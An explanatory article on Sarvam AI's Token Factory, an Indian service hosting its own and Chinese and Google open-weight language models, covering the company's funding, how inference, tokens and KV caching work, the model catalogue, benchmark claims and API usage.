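# Sarvam AI's Token Factory: what the platform offers and how it works

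## Sarvam AI and the basics of serving a language model

Token Factory is a service from the Indian company Sarvam AI that sells access to large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of the models are Sarvam's own, and the rest come from other companies, including Google and the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI. Sarvam runs the models on computers in India and charges by the amount of text they take in and produce. The company announced in a blog post on 17 November 2026 that it had opened the service to developers and enterprises, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026).

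That same day Vivek Raghavan, one of Sarvam's two founders, told the Bengaluru Tech Summit that India was "exporting data and importing intelligence" and risked becoming a digital colony if it kept renting foreign AI. Two days later, Business Standard published *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026), a Bloomberg report on the online anger that a company with government support to build Indian models was selling access to Chinese ones. Whether the speech and the product contradict each other depends on what a company does when it runs somebody else's model.

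### The company and its backers

Sarvam was founded in 2023 and is based in Bengaluru, according to the World Economic Forum's short profile *Sarvam AI*. Raghavan's co-founder, Pratyush Kumar, had worked at IBM Research and Microsoft Research and held a faculty post at IIT Madras, one of India's leading engineering institutes. Peak XV, a venture capital firm that invested in Sarvam, first came across Kumar through AI4Bharat, a project on AI for Indian languages.

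Indian languages were the company's starting point too. An early model, Sarvam-1, was small, with 2 billion parameters. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Adding more usually makes the model more capable and always makes it more expensive to run.) In May 2025, the company made Sarvam-M by further training Mistral Small, an existing French model. In early 2026, it released Sarvam 105B, a model with 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch. Build Fast with AI treats that difference as the main news about the model. In November, Business Standard reported plans for a model with a trillion parameters.

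This kind of work is expensive. Entrepreneur India's *AI Firm Sarvam Turns Unicorn After USD 234M Series B Funding* reports that Lightspeed, another venture capital firm, led a $41 million round in December 2023. Sarvam AI announced its next round on 15 June 2026 in *Announcing Series B*, reporting $234 million towards a planned $300 million, at a valuation of $1.5 billion including the new money. The Indian IT services group HCLTech committed $150 million, Bessemer Venture Partners joined, and existing shareholders Khosla Ventures and Peak XV invested more. Bloomberg dates the $1.5 billion valuation to April 2026, two months earlier. The investors had perhaps settled the price by then, but neither account explains the gap.

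In August Nvidia, which makes the chips Sarvam uses, became a strategic investor through a $75 million extension of the round, according to Kanchwala, in *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor*. By late October Sarvam had raised $346 million of the $399 million that had gone to Indian-language AI startups in 2026, according to data from Tracxn in Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026). Tracxn's figure for Sarvam is higher than the $309 million in the company's two announcements. *Sarvam AI in Talks to Raise $300 Mn at $3 Bn Valuation* (Negi, 2026) described talks about another $250 million to $300 million at twice the June valuation. Sina Finance (2026) credits the story to India's *Economic Times*. As of mid-October, the amount and the valuation could both still change.

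Sarvam's other backer is the Indian government, whose IndiaAI Mission subsidises computing power for domestic AI development. Build Fast with AI puts the programme's budget at ₹10,372 crore, about $1.1 billion. The government selects companies to develop Indian models and gives them cheap access to chips. Sarvam was the first startup selected, according to NVIDIA's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People*, and several others have since launched models through the programme. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that the government could receive a small shareholding in return for its support.

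### Tokens, models and requests

A language model takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. Before anyone can use the model, a developer trains it, which sets its parameters. Token Factory sells inference, which means running the trained model to produce an answer. Inference happens again each time a user asks a question.

Before text enters the model, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, small units that are often parts of words. In English a token averages about three quarters of a word. Other languages can need many more tokens, because many tokenisers were built from mostly English text and break unfamiliar scripts into small fragments. Junior VC's *Can $1.5B Sarvam be India’s Intelligence Infrastructure?* gives the example of a sentence that takes 10 tokens in English and 30 or 40 in an Indian language. Those are a blogger's round numbers, but the gap itself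 is not in doubt, and Sarvam AI's *Sarvam 1* names poor token efficiency for Indian scripts as one reason the company built its own model. Two models with the same price per token can therefore cost a customer quite different amounts for the same paragraph of Hindi.

The calculations run on GPUs, chips that perform many simple operations at once. Engineers first designed them for computer graphics, but they also suit language models, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers. The GPUs also have to hold the model's parameters in memory while they work. In a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, Sarvam 105B takes up 210 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU for AI, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs at least three H100s just to hold the parameters. Most companies don't want to buy and maintain such machines for occasional use, so they rent them.

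Customers rent the models through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another and receives answers. The first worked example in Sarvam AI's *Open-Weight Models*, the company's documentation as it stood on 21 November 2026, is a request for a summary of the causes of the 2008 financial crisis. The customer's program sends Sarvam a message over the internet containing the question, the name of the chosen model, a limit of 4,000 tokens on the reply, and a key, a secret string of characters that identifies the customer's account. The answer comes back as text, which the program can show to a user, store or pass to the next step of a larger job. To try another model, the programmer changes the model's name in the request.

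Sarvam can offer other companies' models because their developers have made them open-weight. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (weights) so that others can run it on their own machines under the terms of a licence. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so anyone who wants to use those models has to go through the developer or a partner it has approved. An open-weight licence often permits modification too. Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* describes how Sarvam built its translation model, Sarvam-Translate, on Google's open-weight Gemma 3. In February 2026 the Indian government's Press Information Bureau credited Sarvam with a platform on which everything was "developed, deployed, and governed entirely in India". That claim was already too strong nine months before the Chinese models arrived,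 because Sarvam-Translate was built on Gemma.

Every model also has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one request, including both prompt and answer. Sarvam AI's *Models* lists, as of 3 December 2026, a window of 128,000 tokens for Sarvam 105B and 1,048,576 for GLM-5.3, a model from Z.AI. In English, 128,000 tokens is roughly 96,000 words, the length of a full novel, so Outlook Business was too modest in comparing it to a long book chapter or several long documents. The same window would hold only a third or a quarter as much text in an Indian language with an English-first tokeniser. A chat fills the window faster than one might expect because the model keeps no memory between requests, so the earlier questions and answers must be sent again with each new question.

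### One question, from prompt to answer

Another example in Sarvam's documentation is the question "What is 17 * 23?" Suppose the tokeniser turns it into ten tokens and the answer takes five, including a final marker that means "stop".

The first phase is prefill, in which the model reads the whole prompt. It can process all ten tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start. At the end of prefill, the model has a probability for every token that could come next, and the system picks one as the first token of the answer.

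The model then writes the rest of the answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode. The system adds the first answer token to the text, the model calculates the probabilities for the next one, and the system picks again. This repeats until the system picks the stop marker. The steps cannot run in parallel because each depends on the token before it.

Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so without storage the model would have to process the entire text again at every step. For the five answer tokens it would process 10, then 11, 12, 13 and 14 tokens, 60 in all. The KV cache avoids this repetition by storing "keys" and "values", two lists of numbers that the model computes for every token in each of its layers. The model uses the keys to work out which earlier tokens matter for the current one, and the values hold what those tokens contribute. With both stored, each decode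 step needs new calculations only for the newest token, and the total falls from 60 to 14. The saving is much larger on longer texts. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500, the total drops from about 5.1 million to 10,499.

Prefill accounts for most of the delay before the first word, at least when the service is not busy, and decode determines how quickly the rest appears. When NVIDIA's engineers helped speed up the smaller Sarvam 30B for voice agents, they worked to a separate target for each phase. In 95 per cent of cases, the first token had to arrive within one second and the gap between later tokens had to stay under 15 milliseconds. At that pace the model produces at least 67 tokens a second, which is much faster than anyone speaks.

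The service can also reuse the cache after the answer is finished. If the next request opens with the same text, as it does in a continuing chat, the service can skip that part of prefill. Sarvam bills the reused text as cached input, at a lower rate.

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and GLM-5.3, the model in Sarvam's example, always does. For 17 × 23, it might first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 3 is 51 before giving 391. The model generates these reasoning tokens in the same decode phase as the answer, and Sarvam bills them as output. They also count towards the limit the customer has set. If the model reaches that limit while it is still reasoning, the customer pays for the tokens and gets an empty answer.

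### Building, hosting and applying a model

To build a model, a company collects text and trains on it for weeks or months to produce a set of weights. It spends almost all of the money for this before the model has any customers. Sarvam used more than 4,096 H100 GPUs, according to Nvidia, and its early clusters were unreliable during month-long training runs.

Hosting means keeping the weights loaded on GPUs and answering requests around the clock. Costs rise with use, and the host also pays for GPUs that sit idle when demand is low. Sarvam was hosting models well before November. In June it reported 10 million API calls a day on its inference platform, triple the number from three months earlier.

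An application is the product that an end user sees. Sarvam makes an assistant called Indus, which the state government of Maharashtra has approved for drafting and translating official documents, and voice agents that phone people in their own languages. Sarvam ran a voice-call campaign to 45 million policyholders for one insurer. NVIDIA says Sarvam reaches 1.4 billion Indians, based on its work for Aadhaar, the national identity system. That figure appears to count everyone Aadhaar covers, and NVIDIA is a supplier to Sarvam and now also a shareholder. Sarvam's own June figure of a little over 2 million interactions a day on its conversational platform is a better guide to actual use.

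In late November, Sarvam AI presented applications, models and the infrastructure for serving them on its website as layers of a single platform, and called the infrastructure "a token factory". The company provides all three layers for Sarvam 105B, but others can also host the model or build applications on it. Anyone can download the weights and host the model without Sarvam, or call it through the API and build an application that competes with Indus.

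For a DeepSeek model on Token Factory, DeepSeek built the model, Sarvam hosts it, and the customer builds the application. The customer's prompts go to Sarvam, and DeepSeek has no part in the exchange. The choice of host therefore determines data residency, which means whether the data stay in a given country while a company stores and processes them. It does not change what the model learned in training. If a model gives a slanted answer about a border dispute when it runs on a server in China, it will tend to give the same answer on a server in India with the same weights and instructions.

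## From Sarvam's own models to a beta of other companies' models, February to October 2026

Token Factory grew out of an API that Sarvam already used to sell its own chat models. On 18 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the company announced Sarvam 105B and the smaller Sarvam 30B. Padmanabhan reported in *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026) that it promised to release both openly. In March it put the weights on Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models, and on AIKosh, the Indian government's repository. The technology site CIOL reports that the licence is Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and modification.

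### How the two models work

Both models use a mixture-of-experts design. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through every parameter. In a mixture of experts, the largest part of a layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Sarvam's models have 128 experts in each such layer, according to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. A small network called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the best six or eight, depending on the model. According to NVIDIA, one further expert processes every token and handles common features. The layer then combines the results and passes them to the next layer, where the routing repeats. During training, a router can send nearly all tokens to the same few experts, leaving the others with little to learn from, so Sarvam added a correction that spreads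 the tokens more evenly.

A model's active parameters are those that a given token passes through. Sarvam 105B has 9 billion, according to ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models*. For Sarvam 30B, the company gave a figure of 1 billion at the summit, as Lokmat Times (2026) reported, and 2.4 billion in its March post. The March figure fits the design better. Each token uses six of the 128 experts, or nearly 5 per cent of the expert parameters. If the experts hold almost all of the 30 billion parameters, those six account for about 1.4 billion, before adding the shared expert and the rest of the model.

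Having few active parameters makes a model cheaper to run because each one requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. If every token passed through all 105 billion parameters, the GPUs would perform about 210 billion operations per token. With 9 billion active, they perform about 18 billion, so the same chips can serve many more customers. Having fewer active parameters also reduces the data the GPUs must fetch from memory for each new token the model writes, but less reliably. A single request needs about 18 gigabytes per token instead of 210, but a busy server handles many requests at once, and their tokens go to different experts, so together they may need nearly all 128.

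The design doesn't save memory, because the GPUs have to hold every expert in case the next token goes to it. Sarvam 105B still needs at least three H100s.

Long prompts take up memory too, because the KV cache grows with every token. To save memory, Sarvam 30B has several attention heads share one set of keys and values, and Sarvam 105B compresses its keys and values. Sarvam 105B had a context window of 128,000 tokens from the start. Padmanabhan reported 32,000 for Sarvam 30B, and by May the API served it with 64,000.

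Over the next few months Sarvam shortened its list of chat models, according to its changelogs *March 2026*, *June 2026* and *July 2026*. In March it removed some Gemma models from the names its API accepted, so Gemma had apparently been on the API before the August beta. Sarvam withdrew the older Sarvam-M in June and Sarvam 30B in July, which left Sarvam 105B as the company's only chat model on the API.

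### What Sarvam announced in July

Sarvam held its first developer conference, Epoch, in Bengaluru on 30 and 31 July. Kanchwala reported in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that the company launched an inference service hosted in India, which let developers run leading AI models without relying on servers abroad. Raghavan connected it to what he called "token sovereignty", the idea that machines in India should meet more of the country's demand for AI computing. The service was a small part of the programme, in which Sarvam also demonstrated new voice models and Kumar promised the trillion-parameter model within six months.

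The news agency ANI reported in *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026) that Sarvam had launched something quite different, "Epoch Builder Edition", a platform for building, fine-tuning and deploying models. It supposedly came with new models of 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens.

ANI almost certainly mistook the event's name for a product's. On the conference website, Sarvam AI's *Builder Edition* refers to the first day, for developers, founders and product leaders. The second day was an Enterprise Edition for executives. The models ANI described are also doubtful. Sarvam's changelogs for July and August include no model of either size, and the company had trained Sarvam 30B on 16 trillion tokens and Sarvam 105B on 12 trillion, far more than ANI's figure. ANI's timetable roughly fits the inference service, with a private preview in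 August and general availability in the last quarter of the year. Perhaps the agency had a garbled summary of several announcements. Kanchwala's account, unlike ANI's, agrees with what Sarvam released in the following weeks.

### The beta

Sarvam introduced the beta in its changelog *August 2026* with two models, GLM-5.2 from Z.AI and Gemma 4 31B from Google. Customers used the same key and the same prepaid credits as for Sarvam's own models, but they first had to ask Sarvam to approve the key. A request with any other key failed before it reached the model. An example error message in the documentation has a request number beginning 20260729, so somebody at Sarvam was probably testing the service on the day before the conference. (The error in the example is that the customer has asked for GPT-4, which Sarvam does not have.)

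Sarvam presented the new models as supplements to its own. *Open-Source Models*, its documentation as of 7 August, advised customers to use Sarvam 105B in most cases and another model only for something Sarvam 105B could not do. Gemma, for example, accepted images, and GLM-5.2 had a context window of 524,288 tokens, four times as large as Sarvam 105B's. Sarvam AI's *GLM-5.2* recommended that model only for tasks that need more than 128,000 tokens.

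By 2 September there was a third model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Sarvam AI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* lists it as text-only, with a context window of 1,048,576 tokens. It had twice the window of GLM-5.2 and cost much less per token. Sarvam's comparison of the two recommended GLM-5.2 for long-context work by customers who had already standardised on GLM.

Sarvam documented faults in the beta. If a customer asked for JSON, a structured data format, while GLM-5.2 was reasoning, the answer came back empty. With Gemma, a customer who turned on the JSON setting and also asked for JSON in the prompt could get only blank space up to the token limit, and paid for all of it. When GLM-5.2 sent its answer piece by piece, the token count sent with it could be far lower than the number Sarvam billed.

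### What Sarvam took responsibility for

In its August documentation, Sarvam limited its support for other companies' models to availability, API keys, billing, limits on how many requests a customer could send, and the working of the API. It did not tune or evaluate these models, publish benchmarks for them or guarantee the quality of their output. It treated their reasoning, factual accuracy, command of languages and refusals to answer as properties of the models themselves, so its support did not cover, for example, wrong answers in Tamil from GLM-5.2. Customers also had to follow each developer's licence. Sarvam warned them not to count on a particular model staying available, since it might update or withdraw these models on a different schedule from its own.

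A host has more influence over a model than this division suggests. In August, Sarvam described Gemma 4 31B as a model that never reasons before it answers, and gave it a context window of 131,072 tokens. By 21 November, Sarvam was offering it under the same name with optional reasoning and twice the context window. Google may have updated the weights, but it seems more likely that Sarvam changed its own set-up. If so, Sarvam's hosting caused the earlier limits, which customers had attributed to the model.

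Sarvam directed customers to Sarvam 105B for Indian languages, saying it had trained and evaluated that model for them. In the evaluation, described in the March post, Sarvam translated 110 English prompts into 22 Indian languages, in both native and Latin script, and had Google's Gemini 3 compare pairs of answers. Sarvam 105B won 90 per cent of the comparisons on average. This was the company's own test, judged by another AI model, and questions translated from English may differ from what people in India ask. More importantly, Sarvam had not evaluated the models in the beta, so it had no results for GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 or DeepSeek V4 Flash when it told customers that its own model would serve them better in Indian languages. The advice may well have been right, given how much Indian-language text Sarvam 105B was trained on.

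### From the beta to the public launch

Sarvam replaced models quickly. By 20 September it had swapped GLM-5.2 for a newer version, which Sarvam AI's *GLM-5.3* still lists as a beta, with access granted key by key. It also replaced DeepSeek V4 Flash with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, and in November it upgraded its own 105B model.

| Developer | In the beta (7 August to 2 September) | After the launch (21 to 24 November) |
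|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | GLM-5.2: 524,288 tokens, text | GLM-5.3: 1,048,576 tokens, text |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B: 131,072 tokens, text and images | Gemma 4 31B: about 262,000 tokens, text and images |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash: 1,048,576 tokens, text | V4.1 Flash 1017: 1,048,576 tokens, text and images |

Unlike GLM-5.2, the newer GLM-5.3 does not let customers turn off reasoning to get faster and cheaper answers.

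For DeepSeek, Sarvam also raised the maximum request size from 10 megabytes to 32 mebibytes, or about 33.6 megabytes, according to Sarvam AI's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* as of 24 November. This matters mainly for images, which customers have to send inside the request, encoded as text that makes them about a third larger. The old limit would have left room for about 7.5 megabytes of images, and the new one leaves room for about 25. English text was already well within the old limit, since a full window of a million tokens comes to about 4 megabytes by Sarvam's rough estimate of four bytes per token.

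Access also widened. As of 21 November, any API key could call seven of the twelve models in the catalogue, including the current versions of all three from the beta. The other five were on Provisioned Throughput, where Sarvam sets up capacity for one organisation on request. This was partly a change of label, since Sarvam wrote in its changelog as of 28 November that the models it had marked as beta were now on Provisioned Throughput and that access worked as before. The changelog also shows that the August warning about withdrawals was justified. Sarvam had by then dropped Kimi K3 and two models called MiMo, all added since 7 August.

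Sarvam dropped the statement about support during the beta. The statement was still in the documentation for DeepSeek V4 Flash on 2 September, but it was missing from the GLM-5.3 page by 20 September, and from the general page of 21 November and the DeepSeek page of 24 November. Sarvam may simply have been shortening its documentation, since it dropped the statement from the GLM page two months before the launch. None of these later pages includes a promise about the quality of the models' answers, so a customer would be unwise to assume that Sarvam now takes responsibility for it.

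Sarvam still recommends Sarvam 105B for Indian-language work, but its advice on reasoning has changed. In August it recommended Sarvam 105B for the best reasoning and for agents (systems in which a model carries out a task in many steps using other programs). In November it recommended GLM-5.3 for coding and agents and called it "the strongest reasoning". Sarvam had told customers in August that it did not evaluate other companies' models, and the November page includes no test results to support the ranking.

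## The models on offer at the November 2026 launch and how customers reach them

Faisal (2026) reports in *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* that Token Factory launched with eight models, six of them Chinese. By 21 November, Sarvam AI listed twelve. The two counts probably cover different things, since leaving out a variant of Sarvam 105B and three models that do not write text reduces the twelve to eight, six of them Chinese.

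| Model | Developer and country | Context window (tokens) | Input | Reasoning by default | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam, India | 128,000 | Text | On (low), optional | Serverless |
| Sarvam 105B Conversations | Sarvam, India | 32,000 | Text | Always off | Serverless |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI, China | 1 million | Text | Always on (max) | Serverless |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Z.AI, China | 1 million | Text, images | Always on (high) | Serverless |
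| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek, China | 1 million | Text, images | On (high), optional | Serverless |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | 1 million | Text | On (high), optional | Provisioned Throughput |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 1 million | Text, images, video | Always on (max) | Provisioned Throughput |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | 256,000 | Text, images | On, optional | Provisioned Throughput |
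| Gemma 4 31B | Google, US | 256,000 | Text, images | Off, optional | Serverless |
| Sarvam Prism | Sarvam, India | 32,000 | Text | None | Serverless |
| Clef | Not named by Sarvam | 64,000 | Text, images | None | Provisioned Throughput |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | Google, US | 8,000 | Text | None | Provisioned Throughput |

The words in brackets are effort levels, which control how much a model reasons before it answers.

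### The chat models

Sarvam recommends its own 105B model for reasoning, coding and agents in Indian languages. As of 28 November, Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* lists support for English and the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. Customers can write the Indian languages in native scripts, in Latin letters, or mixed with English in the same sentence, as many Indians do in text messages. The March evaluation covered 22 Indian languages, more than half of which are not on the current list.

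The Conversations variant has further training for live dialogue and is mainly used in voice agents. Sarvam AI's *Welcome to Model APIs Documentation* describes a voice agent as three calls to the company's services. Saaras, a speech recognition model, turns the caller's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and Bulbul, a speech synthesis model, reads it aloud. The caller hears nothing while the language model works, which is a good reason to keep reasoning off. The smaller context window matters little in phone calls because 32,000 tokens of English would take a couple of hours to say.

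Among the other companies' models, Sarvam suggests GLM-5.3 for software engineering and multi-step agents, and GLM-5.3 Flash for faster work that includes images. It suggests DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 for long documents, and sells a faster variant at a higher price. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a larger model for harder reasoning over text. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the only one that accepts video. Gemma 4 31B answers directly unless the customer asks it to reason, which suits quick questions about a picture. Qwen 3.8 27B is a mid-size model that reasons about text and images.

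These descriptions are only one line long, so a customer choosing between, say, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which have the same context window and accept the same types of input, would have to try both on its own material. Sarvam recommends doing this, and advises programmers to keep the model's name in a settings file so that they can change it easily.

### Models that return numbers

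Many business uses of a language model need only a choice from a short list, such as which department of a bank should receive a customer's message. Sarvam Prism, which Sarvam released in early November, does this kind of work. The customer sends a text, one or more questions about it and the permitted answers, and Prism returns a probability for each answer. For a message about a stolen card, it might return 94 per cent "fraud", 5 per cent "cards" and 1 per cent "loans".

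Prism is built on Sarvam 105B, and Sarvam AI calls it a "System-1" model, after the psychological term for fast, intuitive judgement. Prism writes no text, so it has no long decode phase. *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time*, an ANI news agency report in Free Press Journal, gives a response time of 44 milliseconds, measured on an Nvidia B200, a newer GPU than the H100. A customer would wait somewhat longer because the request also has to travel to Sarvam and back.

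In Sarvam's own tests, Prism averaged 71.8 on three benchmarks, the highest of the 25 decision models that answered in under 100 milliseconds. That ranking excludes slower models, some of which may well be more accurate. On the company's internal test for Indian languages, Prism scored 82.5, ahead of Perplexity Decider v1.2 at 75 and Jev 1.14 at 70.8.

For an automated system, the probabilities matter as much as the scores. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 90 of every 100 answers it gives at 90 per cent are correct. The bank could then let the software handle every message above 90 per cent and pass the rest to a person. When Prism was at least 90 per cent confident, it was wrong 2.2 per cent of the time in English and 4.4 per cent in Indian languages. Both rates are lower than its probabilities implied, and Sarvam found the same at every threshold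 from 50 to 95 per cent. This makes Prism underconfident rather than perfectly calibrated, though a bank would prefer that to overconfidence.

The error rate is twice as high in Indian languages, though. Out of 10,000 messages that clear the threshold, a bank could expect about 220 mistakes if they are in English and 440 if they are in Indian languages. The bank would also need to know how many messages clear the threshold, which ANI doesn't report, because a model can achieve a very low error rate by rarely assigning high confidence.

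Language models sometimes favour an option because of its place in the list. Sarvam also reported that Prism's answers to all 2,000 test questions stayed the same when the options were reordered. This is less impressive than it sounds, because Sarvam put the options into a fixed order before scoring them, so the model saw the same list whatever order the customer had used. The method is useful to customers, but the test can't show whether Prism favours whichever option the sorting puts first.

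Clef, which has 27 billion parameters, does the same job as Prism and also answers questions about images, such as whether a photograph shows a damaged parcel. Sarvam AI added it together with Qwen 3.8 27B and EmbeddingGemma 2, according to the company's changelog.

EmbeddingGemma 2 turns text into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, even when they share no words. To build a search system, a company sends its documents through the model once and stores the vectors. When a user types "how do I get my money back", the program gets a vector for the question and compares it with each stored one. A common method is to multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the 768 products and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is close to 1 for texts on the same subject and much lower for unrelated ones, so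 the refund policy should rank near the top.

The model accepts at most about 8,000 tokens at a time, so the company has to split long documents. Switching to another embedding model later means processing every document again, because vectors from different models aren't comparable.

### The upgraded Sarvam 105B

On Sunday 22 November, Sarvam released new weights for its main model under the name Sarvam-105B-1711. The suffix probably stands for 17 November. Kanchwala, in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, reports that Sarvam claimed better reasoning, instruction following and tool use, and stronger results in Indian languages. The model still has 105 billion parameters. Kanchwala reports that about 10.3 billion are active for each token, up from the 9 billion reported in February. Sarvam describes the upgrade as a change of weights and still lists 128 experts, so the difference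 is more likely due to a different way of counting than to a new design.

Sarvam compared the model with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which Google DeepMind describes in *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* as the fastest and most cost-effective model in its 3.5 series. Sarvam was therefore comparing cheap models for high-volume work, and did not claim to have matched the strongest models from Google or anyone else. Across eight benchmarks for conversational agents, Sarvam's model averaged 73.9, Google's 74.0 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 66.3, according to figures Kanchwala took from an X post by a user named Pratham. Kumar and Sarvam also stressed that the model's price is less than a fifth of Google's.

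Sarvam ran these tests itself. According to the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media (2026), Sarvam noted in the model card, the description published with the weights, that the results did not come from independent audits in places such as banks, call centres or government offices. Sun Media also gives the February version's scores on the same eight tests, which averaged 42.6. On Sarvam's measure for Indian languages, the score rose from 30.1 to 79.1.

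That last comparison is awkward for Sarvam's earlier claims, because the old model won 90 per cent of the comparisons in the company's March evaluation. Both results can be true, since a model may beat weak rivals and still score badly on an absolute scale. But at least one of the tests probably measures something narrower than general ability in Indian languages. Sarvam still quoted the 90 per cent figure in its documentation of 28 November, with a notice about the new weights added above it.

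The February version's low score in an outside test left plenty of room for improvement, which makes a large gain easier to believe. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, gave it 18 points on its Intelligence Index in April. Other open-weight reasoning models of roughly that size scored higher, including Mistral Small 4 with 27 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B with 33, though they use more parameters for each token. Sarvam 105B did better on agent tasks, scoring 25 points, ahead of INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air. However, Artificial Analysis tested the old weights, and the tie with Google's model comes from Sarvam's own tests.

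Faisal also reports that Sarvam said it had doubled the number of tokens the model generates per second on a single Nvidia GPU. This could mean that each customer gets answers twice as fast, or that one GPU serves twice as many customers at the same speed. The second seems more likely, because Sarvam announced the gain together with a price cut of about two thirds, and serving more customers per GPU lowers the cost of each answer. Without the actual figure, readers can't compare the model's speed with the 350 tokens per second that Google DeepMind quotes for Flash-Lite.

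The new version also needs far less hardware. One of the two formats Sarvam published, NVFP4, stores most parameters in four bits (half a byte) instead of two bytes. The file is 65 gigabytes, more than the roughly 53 that 105 billion four-bit parameters would take up, presumably because it also stores scaling factors and keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. It fits on one RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, an Nvidia card with 96 gigabytes of memory, and leaves about 30 gigabytes for the KV cache and other working data. The two-byte format needs at least three H100s. A bank or ministry that does not want to send its data even to Sarvam could run the smaller version on a single workstation, although rounding numbers to four bits usually makes a model somewhat less accurate.

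On the API, Sarvam served the new weights under the existing model names, so by 28 November every customer of Sarvam 105B or the Conversations variant was using them. Customers did not have to change anything, but those who had tested their prompts on the old model were now using a different one. Sarvam lists no API name for the old weights, though anyone who needs them can still host the February release themselves. Sun Media reports a context window of 160,000 tokens for the upgraded model, but Sarvam still listed 128,000 for the API on 28 November, so perhaps the weights can handle more than the service allows.

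### A first call

A new customer registers with Sarvam, receives a small amount of free credit and creates an API key in the online dashboard. The customer then chooses a client, a code library that formats and sends requests. Sarvam has its own, but customers can also use OpenAI's, because Token Factory accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Many companies have adopted that format, and much existing software uses it. To move such a program to Token Factory, a programmer changes the address it sends requests to, the key and the model name. Sarvam also publishes guides for customers leaving OpenRouter, Fireworks AI or Together AI, three American services that sell access to open-weight models.

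The request contains a list of messages, each with a role. A "system" message holds standing instructions from the application's developer, "user" messages come from the person using it, and "assistant" messages are the model's earlier answers. Sarvam AI's *Chat Completion*, the technical reference as of August, rules out writing the first few words of an answer as an assistant message and having the model continue from there, as some programmers do with other services. Sarvam treats such an unfinished message as a finished earlier answer.

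The reply comes back as structured data. Sarvam AI's *Chat Completion API*, as of 23 November, gives an example of a reply to a customer who asked for the capital of India. The reply contains the answer, the name of the model and the number of tokens used, 15 for the prompt and 25 for the answer. Its `finish_reason` field has the value "stop", which means the model finished by itself. If the model reasoned first, its reasoning appears in a separate field. A program can also ask for the answer in pieces as the model writes it. The reasoning then arrives before the answer, and the token count comes at the end.

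All the chat models can also use tools, which are functions in the customer's own program. In Sarvam's example, the customer sends a question about the weather in Mumbai, along with a description of a function that looks up the weather in a given city. The model replies with the function's name and the argument "Mumbai" instead of an answer. The customer's program runs the function, gets 31 degrees and humid, and sends this back with the conversation so far. The model then writes its answer. Because the customer's program runs the function, not the model, the programmer can check each call before running it.

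Customers whose software needs data in a fixed form can send a schema, which describes the fields the answer must contain. In another of Sarvam's examples, the model turns an order for two masala dosas and a filter coffee to Koramangala, a district of Bengaluru, into a list of items with quantities and the name of the city. The schema guarantees the form of the answer, but the model can still get the contents wrong, for example by listing three dosas instead of two, so Sarvam advises customers to check the result before acting on it.

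### Switching models

For a plain question and answer, switching models is nearly always the one-line change Sarvam describes. The exception is Sarvam's own Conversations variant, which works only on version 1 of the API, while the other companies' models work only on version 2. Moving a program from GLM-5.3 to the Conversations variant therefore also means changing the API address. Sarvam 105B is available on both versions.

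Reasoning settings vary by model, API version and request format. Customers can turn reasoning off on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but not on either GLM model or Kimi. To turn it off on Sarvam 105B, they send "none" in version 2 of the API or an empty value in version 1. Version 2 also supports Responses, the newer of OpenAI's two request formats. In that format, GLM-5.3 rejects the reasoning level "max", even though "max" is its default. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accepts "max" in both formats.

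GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Sarvam's own models don't accept images. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash does, but Sarvam AI rejects web links to images, so customers whose previous provider fetched images from links have to download and encode them themselves.

The models also differ in the smaller options they support. A customer can give the API a list of "stop sequences", pieces of text that make the model stop generating. Sarvam 105B, GLM-5.3 and Gemma accept up to four, and the other chat models on version 2 accept more. Token probabilities are not available for GLM-5.3, Gemma and Kimi in the Responses format. Qwen 3.8 27B has a fault similar to one in the beta. If a customer requests structured data with reasoning on, the data ends up in the reasoning field and the answer is empty, so the customer has to turn reasoning off first. No model supports the option in OpenAI's format to return several alternative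 answers to one request, so Sarvam tells customers to send separate requests.

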